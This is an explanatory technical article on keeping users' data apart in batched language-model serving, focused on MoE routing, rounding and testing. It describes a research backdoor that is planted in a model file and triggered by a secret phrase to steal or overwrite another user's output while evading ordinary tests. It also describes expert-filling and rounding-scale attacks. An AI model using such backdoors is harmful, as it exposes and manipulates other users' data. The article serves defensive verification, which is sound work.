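An answer that varies with server load is inconvenient for debugging, audits and some kinds of training, but it does not necessarily reveal anything about another user. Thinking Machines writes that the variation does not come from information leaking across the batch. The order of additions depends on which of a few methods the software picks. In a model without experts, a rounding difference therefore reveals at most roughly how full the batch was, which response times already reveal.

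Foerster and colleagues exploited rounding to recover text, but their attack relied on a rounding scale shared by the whole batch. Thinking Machines, Gond and colleagues, and Chu and colleagues study changes in the order of additions only as a reproducibility problem and do not test whether an attacker could use them.

The concern is somewhat greater for MoE models. If the order of additions depends on each expert's load, an attacker's output might reveal the load on the experts that the attacker's tokens use, but only within a rough range. That load depends on other users' text. An attacker could also try to change a victim's answer by varying the number of requests in the batch, but this could only move the victim between a few slightly different roundings. By contrast, when an expert is full, the victim's token loses that expert's whole contribution.

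For privacy, batch-independent routing removes the direct channel through expert capacity, and reproducible arithmetic is an additional precaution. Batch-invariant kernels on their own cannot make a shared capacity limit safe, because some batches will still exceed it.

### Proving that a model keeps users apart

Even a model with independent routing may mix users' data elsewhere, by accident or by design. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) showed how someone who can edit a model file could build in such mixing. When a prompt begins with a secret phrase, the added operations copy another user's output to the attacker or replace that user's output with the attacker's. The two attacks together added 19 operations to a model with over 4,000, and 8 kilobytes to a 5.7-gigabyte file. Ordinary tests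 would almost certainly miss them, because the test prompts would not contain the phrase.

Küchler and colleagues therefore wrote a program, the Batch Isolation Checker, that examines a model's operations before anyone uses it. It numbers the users in a batch and gives every value a label with two numbers, the lowest and the highest user whose input could have affected it. User 1's input has the label (1, 1) and user 2's has (2, 2). The model's weights have a neutral label because they depend on no user. When an operation combines two values, the labels combine as follows:

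(a, b) ⋆ (c, d) = (min(a, c), max(b, d))

If the two numbers in a label are equal, only one user can have affected the value, whereas if they differ, at least two may have. Two numbers are enough because the check only has to detect whether there was more than one user, not identify them. Combining labels never narrows the range, so no later operation can hide a leak.

The same rule can be applied to routing. Suppose user 1 sends the tokens a1 and a2, and user 2 sends b1 and b2:

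| Operation | Labels of the inputs | Label of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Token choice: rank all experts for a1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Expert choice: rank a1, a2, b1 and b2 for one expert | (1, 1) and (2, 2) | (1, 2) |
| First come: count the places taken when b1 arrives | (1, 1) and (2, 2) | (1, 2) |

In token choice, the top-k selection compares only one token's scores, so the label stays (1, 1). In expert choice, the selection compares every token in the pool, so even a1's result depends on user 2's scores. Its label becomes (1, 2), and the checker reports a possible leak.

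The method can give false warnings. If a model added one user's value to another's and then subtracted it again, the label would still show two users, although the result depended on only one. A warning therefore needs a closer look, although a clean result does prove independence.

### What the checker found

Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 model files from 519 public repositories on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. It proved that 361 files keep users isolated from one another and found leaks in 269. All the leaks came from dynamic quantization with one rounding scale for the whole batch, which Foerster and colleagues later exploited. The checker reached neither result for the remaining 1,050 files. This could happen for several reasons, such as the checker having no rule for one of a file's operations, so it is not a sign of a leak.

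Each proof covers only one fixed set of input sizes. A planted leak could be inactive at the tested sizes but active at others, so Küchler and colleagues recommend checking every version that an operator deploys. Checking took less than 30 minutes per model, even for the most complex ones, but a chatbot server handles very many combinations of batch size and prompt length.

Dropless MoE models are especially hard to check because the checker needs the size of every array in advance, and the number of tokens at each expert varies with the text. Sorting the tokens by expert is also a problem because a token's position in the sorted list depends on everyone's routing. A simple label rule could therefore report a leak even if the software later returned every result to the right token.

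An operator could avoid this problem by checking a slower version of the model in which every expert processes every token and the router gives unselected experts a weight of zero. All the sizes would then be fixed, and each token's result would depend only on its own user's request. But the proof would apply only to that version, and would not rule out a mistake in the sorting or grouped multiplication that the live server uses.

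The checker's result also depends on the server running the model's operations correctly. The checker does not examine the scheduler, the cache or the order in which a GPU adds numbers, so a model that passes can still give slightly different answers to the same request in batches of different sizes.

### Testing by replacing the other requests

An operator can test the live software directly by keeping one request fixed and changing the rest of the batch. Randomness should be off, and the software should record the target's logits and, for every MoE layer, its experts and their scores. Four comparisons distinguish the main causes:

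| What changes | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the same batch runs again | The software is not repeatable even for one batch |
| The order of the requests | First-come places, tie-breaking, or sums that depend on position |
| The text of the other requests, but not their number or lengths | A shared limit, shared experts or a shared rounding scale |
| The number of other requests | Rounding, or a limit that depends on batch size |

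In the first comparison, Verma reran the same prompts with the same attention software, and 0.86% of the answers changed. Without this baseline, an operator might blame other users for differences that occur anyway.

To distinguish routing effects from rounding, the operator should use the records to find the first layer in which anything differs, because later differences may only be consequences of it. If the scores there are identical but the experts are not, the routing rule depends on the batch. If the scores differ in their last digits and two nearly tied experts have changed places, rounding is the more likely cause. A missing expert with a high score suggests a capacity limit. In a fully reproducible mode, any difference is a fault. But that mode uses different kernels, so the operator should also test the normal configuration.

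The replacement requests should include difficult cases, such as long prompts that repeat one token and text that uses the same experts as the target. The test should cover prefill and decode, with prompt chunks and cached prefixes if the service uses them. It should also confirm that the requests ran together. Kadadekar could confirm this for only a minority of requests.

Once the operator has ruled out rounding, a difference in the third comparison can prove that a system is not isolated, but finding no difference cannot prove that it is. If 1,000 randomly chosen batches produce no change, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such batches would. But an attacker doesn't choose batches at random. Hayes and colleagues searched for text that filled the right experts, and a planted leak may respond to only one phrase. Searching for batches that change the target's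 experts is therefore a better test than running many more random ones, though it can also miss a rare case.

Customers can test much less, because they cannot choose the rest of the batch or see the experts. They can send the same prompt at different times, but if the answers vary, they cannot tell whether capacity limits, rounding or a change to the service caused the difference. Neither these tests nor the checker covers hardware side channels, such as the traces Ding and colleagues used to infer each expert's load.
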